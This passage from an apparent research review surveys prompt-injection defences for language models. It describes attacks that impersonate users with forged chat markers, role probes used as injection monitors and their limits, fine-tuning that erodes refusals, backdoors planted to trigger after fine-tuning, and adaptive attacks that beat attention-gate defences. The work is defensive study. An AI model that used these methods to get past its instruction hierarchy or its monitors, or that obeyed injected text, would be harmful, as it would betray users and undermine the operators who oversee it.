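They checked the idea on a real model by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen3.5-27B to identify the speaker correctly, one under misleading content and the other under fake markers. The figures below are the shares of correct answers on types of injection that neither copy had trained on:

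| Injection | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy perfectly handled new examples of the attack it had trained on, but its training barely helped against the other attack. This may explain why a leading model can resist ordinary injections and still obey a forged user message.

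A developer could train on both kinds, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models trained this way may resist the attacks in their paper. They did not report a model trained on both, and they expect attackers would find other cues. StruQ trained models on imitation delimiters, and those models still failed against closer imitations, which supports their expectation.

### How much do the real tokens matter?

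These results seem to conflict with those of Zhan and colleagues, who found that reserved tokens account for most of a forged template's effect on three of four open models. Other work supports their finding. In *Separator Injection Attack*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four older open models two questions in one message. Putting a user marker between the questions made the models favour the second one 95.6% of the time on average. Zhan and colleagues also cite ChatInject's appendix, where writing the forged markers in look-alike Unicode characters reduced the attack's success rate on a large Qwen3 model from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate Chang and colleagues report for a plain injection on that model.

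Both sets of results can hold because a cue can be strong without being necessary. In the two-layer formula, a model with $\eta$ between 0 and 1 gives more weight to a real marker than to a fake one, but it still gives the fake one some weight, and misleading content can add to that weight. After Zhan and colleagues removed the reserved tokens, the forged template still succeeded in 11% to 40% of direct-harm cases on the three models where those tokens mattered most.

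The attacks also differed in quality. Zhan and colleagues' main comparison used one fixed forged block per model. Edelman and colleagues developed a fuller fake conversation, which they think is why their attack works better. Zhan and colleagues' search for alternative spellings supports this view, since it recovered most of the lost success without any reserved tokens. The two teams also measured success differently. A raw success rate counts a refusal of a harmful order as resistance, while a ratio of that rate to the rate for the real user's requests does not.

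The choice of models probably matters too. In Zhan and colleagues' study, only Qwen3-8B followed split markers almost as readily as real ones, and mainly when it could reason first. If leading models work out the structure of a conversation in a similar way, better reasoning could make them more vulnerable to a good imitation. Nobody outside the companies that make these models can check this directly, because the test requires control over how the tokenizer encodes the input.

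Ye and colleagues' claim that style overrides markers needs a similar qualification. In their probe tests, a genuine tool marker began the message and user-like text followed it. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the attacker inserted a real marker immediately before the order. A nearby marker may well override style where a distant one doesn't. Operators should therefore still block reserved tokens in untrusted text, but should not expect that to stop impersonation.

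### Comparing the inferred role with the true one

The server always has a correct record of who wrote each message, even when the model gets it wrong. Edelman and colleagues use this record to build a detector. If the model treats part of a tool result as the user's words, the server can raise an alarm.

The easiest way to find out which role the model has inferred is to ask it. This worked on ordinary role spoofing, but an attacker can add a sentence telling the model to attribute everything to a tool. With that sentence, the method caught none of the injections on Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

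Role probes avoid the problem because they read the activations directly. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on artificial conversations with real role markers and messages made of random tokens. These messages have no style or meaning, so the probe has to learn the internal signal for a role. The training data contains no attacks, so the probe can't memorise their wording. In use, the probe scores every token in a tool result and takes the highest score as the score for the whole message, so an attacker can't hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text.

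On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight tries, with no false alarms on 2,156 clean runs and conversations. They did better than probes trained directly on injections and the best of more than 100 versions based on Ye and colleagues' method, which trains on single messages instead of conversations. Adding the sentence that had defeated the questioning method did not help the attacker.

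The probes also need little extra computation. They raised no false alarms in 2,156 cases, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 700, which could be a nuisance for an agent that reads thousands of documents. The near-perfect result also comes from a curve computed by trying every possible threshold on the test data, whereas an operator must pick one in advance.

Other studies of probes give reasons for caution. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examined probes trained to recognise injections, a type that Kale and Vishwanath say Anthropic runs on tool outputs in many of its products. Standard versions flagged a median of 80% of conversations from which the researchers had removed only the injection. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training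 data cut these rates to 17% and 11%.

Training on random tokens should avoid both errors, since it offers neither shortcut. But Edelman and colleagues did not test a dedicated set of harmless look-alikes, such as support logs that quote a customer or programming guides that print a chat template. The model might mistake such text for a user's message even when it contains no attack.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted version of Ye and colleagues' probe on 2,000 varied injections per model. They report AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe scored 0.71 on a Qwen3.6 model and 0.77 on a Gemma 4 model. Counting only successful attacks raised those scores to 0.82 and 0.80. Their version measured how closely text resembled a system message, while most agent injections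 imitate a user, so the study doesn't test Edelman and colleagues' detector. It shows that the results of role probes vary a lot with how researchers train and apply them.

A role probe also detects only role confusion. If a model correctly recognises a sentence as tool output and obeys it anyway, the inferred role matches the true one, so the probe does not flag it. No one has shown that these probes withstand an attacker who optimises text against them. Kale and Vishwanath note that an attacker who knows about a probe can search for inputs that make the activations look harmless, but they did not test their own probes against this.

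No published study appears to have tested role probes on a poisoned model. Gupta and Tembey, and Yu and colleagues, explicitly assume that the attacker does not control the weights. Whether a probe would help probably depends on how the backdoor works. The probe should detect a trigger that makes the model treat tool text as a user's message, but it would probably miss one that makes the model obey text it still represents as tool output. Researchers could test this by running role probes, with and without the secret phrase, on the models that Chen and colleagues poisoned before hierarchy training.

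## Does later fine-tuning wear the hierarchy away?

Later fine-tuning probably weakens the hierarchy, but direct evidence is scarce. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a hierarchy-trained model on harmless data and measured its resistance to prompt injection before and after. Studies of refusals offer only an analogy. Models also learn to refuse late in training, and fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples can make a model comply with most harmful requests.

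The risk also depends on who controls the fine-tuning. A company may train its email assistant on its own harmless correspondence, without intending to change whose orders the assistant follows. In other cases, an attacker may have supplied some of the training data, or someone who holds the weights may want to remove the defence.

### Obedience before and after

The closest measurements are of general instruction following. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen3-8B acknowledged non-food queries 99.6% of the time before it was fine-tuned for nutrition questions and 10.7% afterward, which the paper attributes to forgetting how to follow instructions. *CapTrack* (2026), a set of tests for forgetting, found that instruction tuning made models worse at keeping track of commitments over several turns, by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma. A system message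 is this kind of commitment because it has to hold for the whole conversation.

Neither result involves an attacker. A model tuned on one narrow task might ignore both the developer's rules and Bob's injected order because it now does only that task. Its attack success rate (ASR) would fall even though it also obeyed the system message less, so a test that counted only successful injections would show an improvement.

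The PoisonedAlign experiments come closest to testing whether fine-tuning on an attacker's data weakens the hierarchy, but they compared poisoned tuning with clean tuning, so they don't show how much the clean tuning changed the model. Promptfoo, which makes testing software for language models, describes a "prompt injection attack" on which Llama 3.1 8B's security score fell from 0.95 to 0.15 after tuning on cybersecurity data. Despite its name, the attack asks the model for a phishing email or malware, so it tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, not how it handles conflicts between sources.

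### A hundred harmless examples

The finding about refusals goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful replies on average, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

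Guo, Chen and colleagues (not the team behind *IH-Challenge*) reported a sharper example in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026). They used preference training to make Llama-3.1-8B refuse every request in a benchmark of harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. Fine-tuning on 100 examples raised harmful compliance from 0% to 66.96%, and using 5,000 examples raised it only slightly more, to 67.88%.

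The researchers ran the same test on other versions of the model, tuning either all the weights or only a small adapter (LoRA). They also tracked general knowledge with MMLU.

| Starting model | Tuned weights | Harmful compliance: before, after 100, after 5,000 | MMLU: before, after 100, after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | all | 6%, 75%, 71% | 69%, 55%, 28% |
| Standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | adapter | 6%, 2%, 45% | 69%, 68%, 65% |
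| With 10,000 extra refusal examples | all | 0%, 60%, 68% | 63%, 47%, 28% |
| With 10,000 extra refusal examples | adapter | 0%, 11%, 31% | 63%, 65%, 63% |

Tuning all the weights on 5,000 examples nearly ruined the model, leaving its MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing. No company would deploy that model, so the adapter rows are a better guide to practice. After adapter tuning on 5,000 examples, the standard model complied with 45% of harmful requests but had lost only three points on MMLU, too little to alert a developer who ran only that test.

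Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one pass through Dolly substantially raised the harmfulness of models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, so the effect is not limited to the smallest models. But in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) tuned models of one to three billion weights on medical, legal and financial data, and the ASR of the safety-trained ones rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average. Even with the same one-billion-weight model and the same data, Fraser and colleagues got harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the random seed.

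Models that learned to refuse through preference training, as in SecAlign, may hold up somewhat better. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that they usually had the lowest attack success rates after harmless fine-tuning, although the rates could still rise a lot.

There is much less evidence about leading models. GPT-3.5 Turbo is old, and the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-4o mini described earlier used poisoned data.

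### Why harmless data does damage

Fine-tuning doesn't seem to remove a model's ability to recognise harm. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that after fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama-3-8B still separated harmful from harmless requests internally, but its activations had shifted towards compliance. Guo and colleagues found that the internal signal for refusing also survived, but that a signal for complying became stronger than it.

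Their explanation for why this happens so quickly is geometric. Let $\Delta$ be the change that later tuning makes to the weights, and let $D$ measure how far the model's replies to harmful requests have moved from those of the safe model. For small changes:

$$D(\Delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \lambda_i \,(v_i \cdot \Delta)^2$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the space of weights, and $\lambda_i$ is how sensitive the refusals are to changes in that direction. If a few of the $\lambda_i$ are much larger than the rest, a small change that happens to point partly along those directions can remove the refusals while leaving most other abilities intact. In Llama-3.1, before the extra safety training, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions.

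Some of the evidence for this account is weaker than it looks. Copying the safe model's final-layer activation into the tuned model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing, but that activation almost directly determines the first token of the reply, so the figure would be high whatever had caused the damage. The better evidence is that refusals return easily, even with remedies that could not teach the model much about harm. After tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%. Starting the reply with an apology cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of the model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

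*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in small models trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning suppressed old behaviour quickly, but the representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer training.

An earlier explanation was that fine-tuning damages safety because of a minority of examples whose gradients happen to oppose it. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Harmful compliance still exceeded 52% in every version of Llama, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Avoiding conflicting examples usually reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

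It is unclear what this implies for the hierarchy. Ordinary tuning data nearly always rewards following the instructions in the text, and a model that becomes more compliant in general should also become more likely to obey Bob. But a harmful request normally comes from the user, whom the model has learned to obey, while Bob's order comes from behind a marker that the model has learned to distrust. That difference might protect the hierarchy, as long as tuning doesn't change how the model responds to the marker.

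### Relapse, or a change in every model?

An October 2026 study shows how easily researchers could misread a test of erosion. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained models to give the same answer to a multiple-choice question with or without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". This resembles hierarchy training more than refusal training does, because the model learns to ignore part of its input. The team then fine-tuned the models for 125 steps on harmless instructions.

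Take Gemma-2-2B, trained with a method that matches the model's internal activations with and without the hint. Wrong hints misled it on 24.1% of the questions it could otherwise answer, compared with 49.0% for the original model. After harmless tuning, the figure rose to 33.0%. The model seems to have lost 8.9 of the 24.9 points it had gained, or 36%. But the same tuning raised the original model's figure from 49.0% to 58.9%, and that model had no consistency training to lose. The corrected relapse is:

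$$R = \frac{(m_1 - m_0) - (o_1 - o_0)}{o_0 - m_0} = \frac{8.9 - 9.9}{24.9} \approx -4\%$$

Here $m$ is the trained model's rate, $o$ is the original model's, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the harmless tuning. By this measure, relapse on Gemma was statistically indistinguishable from zero for all four training methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest relapse was 16%, with a margin of error that included zero.

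The tuning made every model easier to mislead, including the original model used as a control. Without that control, a researcher would have concluded that the tuning undid the consistency training, a problem that calls for a different remedy.

The correction identifies the cause of the rise but doesn't make the model safer. With the most effective method, Llama's rate went from 4.2% to 19.2%, while the original's went from 55.5% to 69.9%. Both rose by about 15 points, but an attacker's chance of success against the trained model more than quadrupled. Some relapse also sometimes remained after the correction for kinds of hint that were absent from training. On Gemma, two of the methods lost 42% and 50% of their improvement on such hints, though that improvement was small to begin with. Injections will usually differ from the training examples, so this result is probably more relevant to security.

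### Tuning with a different chat template

A company that fine-tunes a model may use a different chat template or none. This should matter, because the ranking depends on role markers, but there is very little evidence. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) note in *A Few Steps Further* that earlier researchers overturned the reported results of two safety defences by changing details such as the random seed, the data or the prompt template. Paramkusham tuned models in a plain instruction format and tested them with the models' own chat templates. Harmful compliance rose only slightly, which might suggest that the mismatch protected the models, but the study had no matched format for comparison.

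The rest of this paragraph is therefore inference. If the company drops the template during tuning but uses it again afterwards, the new examples never directly reward ignoring a marker. The ranking may then hold up better, unless the habit of obeying carries over once the template returns. If the company also drops the template at run time, the model has to guess each role from content and position. Keeping the template but pasting documents into the user's message is a mistake that is harder to notice. The model then gives the documents the user's authority, and no amount of hierarchy training can correct this.

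### When someone wants the defence gone

A small amount of hostile data can severely weaken refusals. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 ordinary dialogue summaries and 100 harmful answers, and its attack success rate rose from 4% to 98%. Hostile examples can work even when they look harmless. With 100 examples that only changed the model's identity, the rate reached 75%. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) describes several attacks that use only harmless text. One adds to every training prompt a system instruction that recasts the model as an absolutely obedient agent. This exploits the authority that hierarchy training gives to system messages.

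An attacker can plant behaviour in a model's weights that appears only after the victim fine-tunes the model, even on harmless data. In *All-in-One* (2026), researchers planted two such attacks in Llama-3.1-8B. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of ordinary prose, the attacks succeeded 71% and 93% of the time, and the rates were still high after 1,500 steps. On programming data, one attack never took effect and the other reached 14% before falling to zero. A company could therefore fine-tune the model on one dataset, find nothing wrong, and then trigger the attack by fine-tuning on another.

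Someone who holds the weights can also simply train for longer. Several defences try to prevent this by making safety robust to small changes in the weights, which means minimising the worst case:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{B}} \; L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model is both safe and useful, and $\mathcal{B}$ is a limited set of changes around the released weights $\theta$. The defence gives no guarantee outside $\mathcal{B}$, and every training step can move the model closer to the edge of $\mathcal{B}$. Other defences train the model against a short simulated attack, and they likewise give no guarantee against a longer one. The defender has to choose these limits before the attacker decides how long to train.

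Zloczower and colleagues tested six such defences on four open models, fine-tuning each for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1 with the highest learning rate, the defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The only clear success was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness low throughout on Zephyr-7B. In some other runs, the model became harmful only by losing general ability, a partial success for the defender.

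For the published hierarchy defences, removal takes even less effort. Anyone who can download the SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct can download the undefended original.

### Filtering, mixing and retesting

GradShield scores each training example by whether learning it would make the model less safe. In simplified form:

$$h(x) = \nabla_\theta L(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta S$$

$L(x)$ is the training loss on example $x$. $S$ is a safety score that compares how strongly the model favours "I" (as in "I can't help") and "Sure" as the first word of its reply to a harmful request. Training moves the weights against the gradient of $L$, so a positive $h$ means the example would lower $S$. The method first fine-tunes on all the examples and tests the model. If the model fails, the method removes the examples with the highest $h$ and starts again.

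In the test with 100 harmful answers, this cut the ASR from 98% to 1% with no loss on the summarising task. When half the data was harmful, one round of filtering left the ASR at 26%, and a second lowered it to 1%. Adapting the method to the hierarchy looks straightforward, as $S$ could be SecAlign's margin between the reply to the user and the reply to the injection. Nobody has reported trying this, and the adapted method wouldn't catch a secret trigger that has no effect on the test inputs. Hu and colleagues exclude backdoors for a similar reason.

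Filtering is less effective when all the data is harmless. DataShield ranks examples by how far they push the model's activations towards compliance. Dropping the riskiest 20% of 10,000 Alpaca examples reduced harmful compliance in Llama-3.1 from 61.75% to 32.5%, still about three times the original 11%. One would expect this if much of the damage comes from general drift rather than a few bad examples.

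Another option is to mix hierarchy examples into the new data, but mixing in safety examples has had erratic results. In the GradShield experiments, the ASR with safety examples mixed in was 93% for one harmful dataset, 0% for another and 8% for the identity examples. Paramkusham mixed in replies that people had preferred in conversations with an assistant, and the ASR rose by 9.6 points on average, perhaps partly because not all of those replies were refusals. Hierarchy examples should therefore probably show real conflicts between sources, in the format the model will receive. A short round of training on them after the fine-tuning may also help, since 50 safety examples restored refusals even after tuning on 5,000 harmless examples.

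The source of the answers in the tuning data matters too. Fraser and colleagues found far less damage when they replaced the human-written answers with the model's own. Meta SecAlign also benefited from training on the model's own answers. This approach suits data meant to preserve behaviour, but a company usually fine-tunes a model to change its answers.

None of these measures is reliable enough to replace testing after every update. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, warns that testing on examples like the training data can miss weaknesses that fine-tuning introduces. The scoring also needs checking. Paramkusham saw an apparent collapse in Llama's safety because the program that counted refusals searched for straight apostrophes and missed the ones where the model had written "I can’t" with a curly apostrophe.

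### A before-and-after test

The models for a direct test already exist. Jia and colleagues downloaded the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its StruQ and SecAlign versions, so the original can serve as the control. A test could run as follows:

1. Measure all three models on at least 1,000 injections, on conflicts between the system message and the user, and on harmless tasks that require acting on a tool's output.
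2. Fine-tune each model on the same harmless examples with the same settings, using five random seeds. Dolly and a narrow dataset, such as nutrition questions, would both be suitable. Alpaca would not, because Chen and colleagues built SecAlign's training data from it.
3. Repeat every measurement after 100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples. Use the same fixed injections, and run a new adaptive search with the same budget each time.
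4. Repeat the tuning without the chat template, with the model's own answers, and with hierarchy examples mixed in.

The erosion specific to the hierarchy is the defended model's change in ASR minus the control's:

$$E = (D_1 - D_0) - (U_1 - U_0)$$

Suppose SecAlign's ASR rises from 1% to 12% and the undefended model's rises from 60% to 66%. Then $E$ is 11 − 6 = 5 points. The raw rates should be reported with it, because $E$ alone doesn't show that Bob's chance of success has risen twelvefold. The test also needs injections that the undefended model sometimes resists. If that model already fails 99% of the time, its ASR has almost no room to rise, and nearly all of SecAlign's increase would look like erosion.

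The number of injections matters because the defended models start with attack success rates so close to zero. StruQ's original test used 208 attempts, and zero successes in that many is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. With zero successes in 1,000 attempts, that limit falls to 0.3%.

Running a refusal benchmark on the same checkpoints would take little extra work and would test whether fine-tuning affects the hierarchy the way it affects refusals. If refusals collapse after 100 examples while the injections still fail, the research on refusals is a poor guide to the hierarchy.

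## Does building the role signal into the network help?

Building the role signal into the network makes models more resistant to ordinary injections and prevents attackers from forging the signal by typing it. But the model still learns from examples how to respond to the signal, and that response can fail. In the most demanding test so far, an attacker who could not change the signal still succeeded in 90% of cases.

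### A label that text cannot write

The server already knows who wrote each message, and it can give the network this information separately instead of through the tokens. It attaches a label $c_i$ to each token $t_i$, and the model computes:

$$p_\theta(t_{n+1} \mid (t_1, c_1), \dots, (t_n, c_n))$$

Bob chooses the tokens of his email, but the server labels all of them "data", so even an exact copy of a role marker is labeled "data". Every token also carries its own label, whereas a role marker may be thousands of tokens away from the text it applies to.

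As with separate tokenization, the server has to keep trusted and untrusted text apart until it has labelled them. Adding labels also requires changing the network and retraining at least part of it, so a customer who rents a closed model can't do it.

### An added vector or a rotation

The designs encode the role label differently. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one learned vector for each of four roles (system, user, data and the model's own output) and adds it to the vector of every token with that role. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation takes the numbers in a vector two at a time and turns each pair $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. It is fixed, so it adds no learned parameters, but fine-tuning has to teach the rest of the network to process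 the rotated vectors.

Suppose the word "forward" has the vector (3, 1), and training has produced the role vectors (0.2, 0.4) for the user and (−0.5, 1) for data. (Real vectors have thousands of numbers.)

| Design | "forward" in the user's request | "forward" in Bob's email |
|---|---|---|
| Added role vector | (3, 1) + (0.2, 0.4) = (3.2, 1.4) | (3, 1) + (−0.5, 1) = (2.5, 2) |
| Rotation | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

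The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, since their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Both properties hold for every word. An added vector shifts every word by the same amount, which is learned in training.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on ordinary instructions, with no hostile examples. Four handwritten injections succeeded an average of 49% of the time with reserved delimiters alone and 34% with role vectors added. After StruQ-style training on injections, both versions resisted familiar attacks almost perfectly. When the researchers put the injected text at both the start and the end of the data, attacks succeeded 17% of the time without role vectors and 10% with them. The two versions' answer-quality scores stayed within two points.

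Zverev and colleagues could not reproduce most of this benefit. Role vectors lowered the attack success rate only from 45% to 44% on the same base model, with similar training data and a test modelled on the one Wu and colleagues used. Neither paper explains the difference, so the benefit may depend on details of the training.

Rotation did better in Zverev and colleagues' tests of six open models with 7 to 13 billion weights. On average, it reduced the ASR from 45.6% to 28.1% on one set of injections and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another, with little change in usefulness. The effect varied widely between models. On the first set, the ASR fell from 33% to 10% for Mistral-7B but only from 43% to 41% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 47% to 8%, but the undefended version's ASR had a standard deviation of 29 points across three training runs.

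The label seems to cause the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words their unrotated vectors and changed nothing else, the model followed the injected instructions almost twice as often. With either added vectors or rotation, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data at the input. In the later layers, its accuracy with added vectors dropped to roughly what it was on an ordinary model, but it stayed higher with rotation.

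### Gaps and separate streams

Wang and colleagues found that models treat text near the start of the input as authoritative, and then put the role signal into the position numbers. If the last system token is at position $k$, the first user token goes to position $k + 1 + d$ instead of $k + 1$. With $d = 512$, a system message at positions 0 to 8 is followed by a user message that starts at 521. The order of tokens within each message stays the same.

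On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap raised resistance to one set of system-message extraction attacks from 33% to 62%. Resistance to a set of hijacking attacks rose only from 33% to 37%, and resistance to another extraction attack fell from 90% to 85%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed. Adding training examples with the roles swapped helped more than the gap did, and combining the two gave some further protection.

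A gap is also a weaker label than a role vector. Position 600 could be in the middle of a long system message or near the start of a user message that follows a short system message, so the model has to detect the jump in position numbers to tell the two apart. Wang and colleagues tested only two roles, system and user.

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, went further and abandoned the single sequence. Each role has its own stream of tokens, and at every step the model reads one token from each input stream and writes one to each output stream. This format needs no role markers. The network receives the token $y_t^{(h)}$, at step $t$ of stream $h$, as:

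$$x_{(h,t)} = \text{Embed}(y_t^{(h)}) + e_h$$

Here $e_h$ is a learned vector for the stream, so this method also adds a role vector. Each stream numbers its positions from zero, so if the same word appears at the same step of two streams, only $e_h$ distinguishes the two copies at the input. The streams are not isolated, because every token can attend to all earlier steps of every stream. Su and colleagues suggest that later versions could restrict which streams can attend to which.

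Two small models were trained on ordinary instructions with a role signal built into the network. On a set of indirect injections, the attack success rate fell from 76% to 42% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 42% for Qwen3-4B. Instruction following stayed about the same for Qwen2.5-7B and improved for Qwen3-4B. Attacks from Gandalf, a game in which players try to extract a password, still succeeded about 96% of the time. The drops on indirect injections are real improvements, but 42% is far above the 2% or less that StruQ's training achieved against handwritten attacks on other models. Models seem to need training on conflicting instructions as well as a role signal.

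### Gates on attention

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, published in October 2026, combined a label with that kind of training. Their design leaves the token vectors alone and changes how much attention each token gets. The server labels tokens as trusted, untrusted or template. If an attention head gives token $j$ the score $s_j$, its new attention weight is:

$$\tilde{a}_j = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_n, c_j})\, e^{s_j}}{\sum_i \sigma(g_{c_n, c_i})\, e^{s_i}}$$

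The gate $\sigma(g_{c_n, c_j})$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the label $c_n$ of the attending token and the label $c_j$ of the token it attends to. Suppose the terms $e^{s_j}$ add up to 2 for the user's request and 6 for Bob's order. Without the gates, Bob's order gets 75% of the head's attention. With gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the totals become 2 and 0.6, and the order's share falls to 23%.

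Each head has its own gates, so a head that follows instructions can give the email no attention while other heads still attend to it. Shilov and colleagues trained only the gates, on the same kind of preference data that SecAlign uses. Llama-3.3-70B needs 46,080 gate values, whereas the SecAlign adapter for the same model has 349 million weights.

Training only a small number of values seems to preserve the model's usefulness. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, when the prompt contains only trusted text. In the five-example version, the prompt includes five solved questions before the real one.

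| Defence | GPT-OSS-20B, no examples | GPT-OSS-20B, five examples | Llama-3.3-70B, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 68.3% | 56.3% |
| SecAlign | 71.6% | 59.4% | 16.1% |
| ASIDE | 71.7% | 52.1% | not tested |
| Attention gates | 72.3% | 67.2% | 54.8% |

The SecAlign version of Llama often answered one of the solved questions instead of the last question. When each solved question had its own turn in the conversation, the model's accuracy was 54.0%. It had apparently learned another wrong rule about which instruction to follow. The gates depend only on labels, so they can hardly learn a rule about wording or order.

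ASIDE had a worse problem with tools. With ASIDE, GPT-OSS-20B completed 9 of AgentDojo's 95 harmless tasks, and in 79 of the 95 it got no result from a tool. In one case it said it was fetching a to-do list and then stopped. ASIDE's inventors designed it for single exchanges, not for agents that reason and call tools. Still, three of the inventors also worked on *Heads of Security*, and the team tried several ways of adapting the method.

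Gates have drawbacks in agent tasks too. At the setting used for the main results, they cut the ASR on AgentDojo from 23.8% to 1.1%, while completion of harmless tasks fell only from 66.3% to 63.2%. But on AgentDyn, a newer set of agent tasks, completion fell from 58.3% to 41.7%. A gentler setting kept completion at 55.0%, with an ASR of 8.9%. When asked to flag injected instructions in emails, the gated model flagged 3% of them, compared with 11% for the undefended model.

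### The label is fixed, but the response is learned

None of these designs contains a rule that prevents the network from following instructions in data. The label marks where a token came from, and the weights or gates determine what effect that has. Unlike a processor in user mode, a labelled model can still follow an instruction marked as data if it is persuasive enough.

Shutting off untrusted text would stop this, but then the assistant couldn't read the email. Shilov and colleagues nearly did this by replacing the learned gates with one very low gate for all untrusted text. The attack success rate fell below 0.4% on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 22.6% and 2.7% of the users' tasks, respectively. Any useful setting lets some of Bob's text influence the answer, and an attacker can search for text that best exploits that influence.

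Shilov and colleagues ran two such searches. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write injections without access to the target's weights. Against GPT-OSS-20B, the best attacker succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. The gates did much better than earlier defences, but these results may overstate their robustness. The attacker trained against the gated GPT-OSS model succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. When GPT-OSS used less reasoning, the best attacker beat the gates 36% of the time.

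The second search used the model's weights. Shilov and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improve the attack specifically against the gates over 50 rounds. On 100 cases from InjecAgent, the attack eventually succeeded in 95% of cases on the undefended GPT-OSS model, 100% with SecAlign and 90% with gates. With gates, it needed about three times as much computing power to reach 50%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 12 of 20 cases without a defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with gates, but the sample is too small to rank the two defences.

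The labels were correct in all of these cases. The attacker won by finding text that the model obeyed despite its label.

### Which attacks should fail, and which could remain?

| Attack | What the label should do | Published test |
|---|---|---|
| A real reserved marker in untrusted text | the marker can't change the label, so the attack should mostly fail | apparently none |
| A fake answer followed by a new task | weaken the attack | ASR fell from 98% to 43% with role vectors |
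| Text in the user's style | help only if the model trusts the label more than the style | indirect evidence for gates |
| A search using the weights | slow the search down | 90% against gates |
| Poisoned examples that reward obeying data | little, if the poison has the data label too | apparently none |

Labels should handle forged reserved markers better than any other attack, so the lack of tests is surprising. Edelman and colleagues point out that the studies of role vectors, position gaps and separate streams did not test injections with forged special tokens. Zverev and colleagues argue that their fixed labels prevent delimiters in outside content from taking over a role, but they report no separate test of this. Shilov and colleagues report no such test for gates.

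The designs probably differ in how they handle forged markers. Rotation puts a forged marker's vector at right angles to the real one. Adding a vector may leave the two fairly close, and Zhan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 obeyed a nearby vector as readily as the marker's own. Gaps and gates don't change the marker's vector, so any attention head that still reads untrusted text receives a forged marker with the same vector as a real one. Using role labels is therefore no reason to stop re-encoding typed markers.

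The fake-answer attack in the table is the closest published test of a forged conversation. Wu and colleagues ran it on Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on ordinary chats. When they also trained the model on conflicts between sources, the attack succeeded 41% of the time without role vectors and 26% with them. To study user style, Shilov and colleagues used Ye and colleagues' role probes and found that gates made injected text look less like a user's message inside the network. That is encouraging, but nobody seems to have run Edelman and colleagues' full impersonation attack on a labelled model.

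An attacker could also poison the hierarchy-training records, so that the model learns to obey data containing a trigger even though the server labels everything correctly. Labels might still help against the poisoned examples that beat SecAlign, because those had no data section. The model would have seen the trigger only in text labelled as instructions, and Bob's copy of it would be labelled as data. But fine-tuning also teaches the model that a word means the same thing under both labels, so the backdoor might still work.

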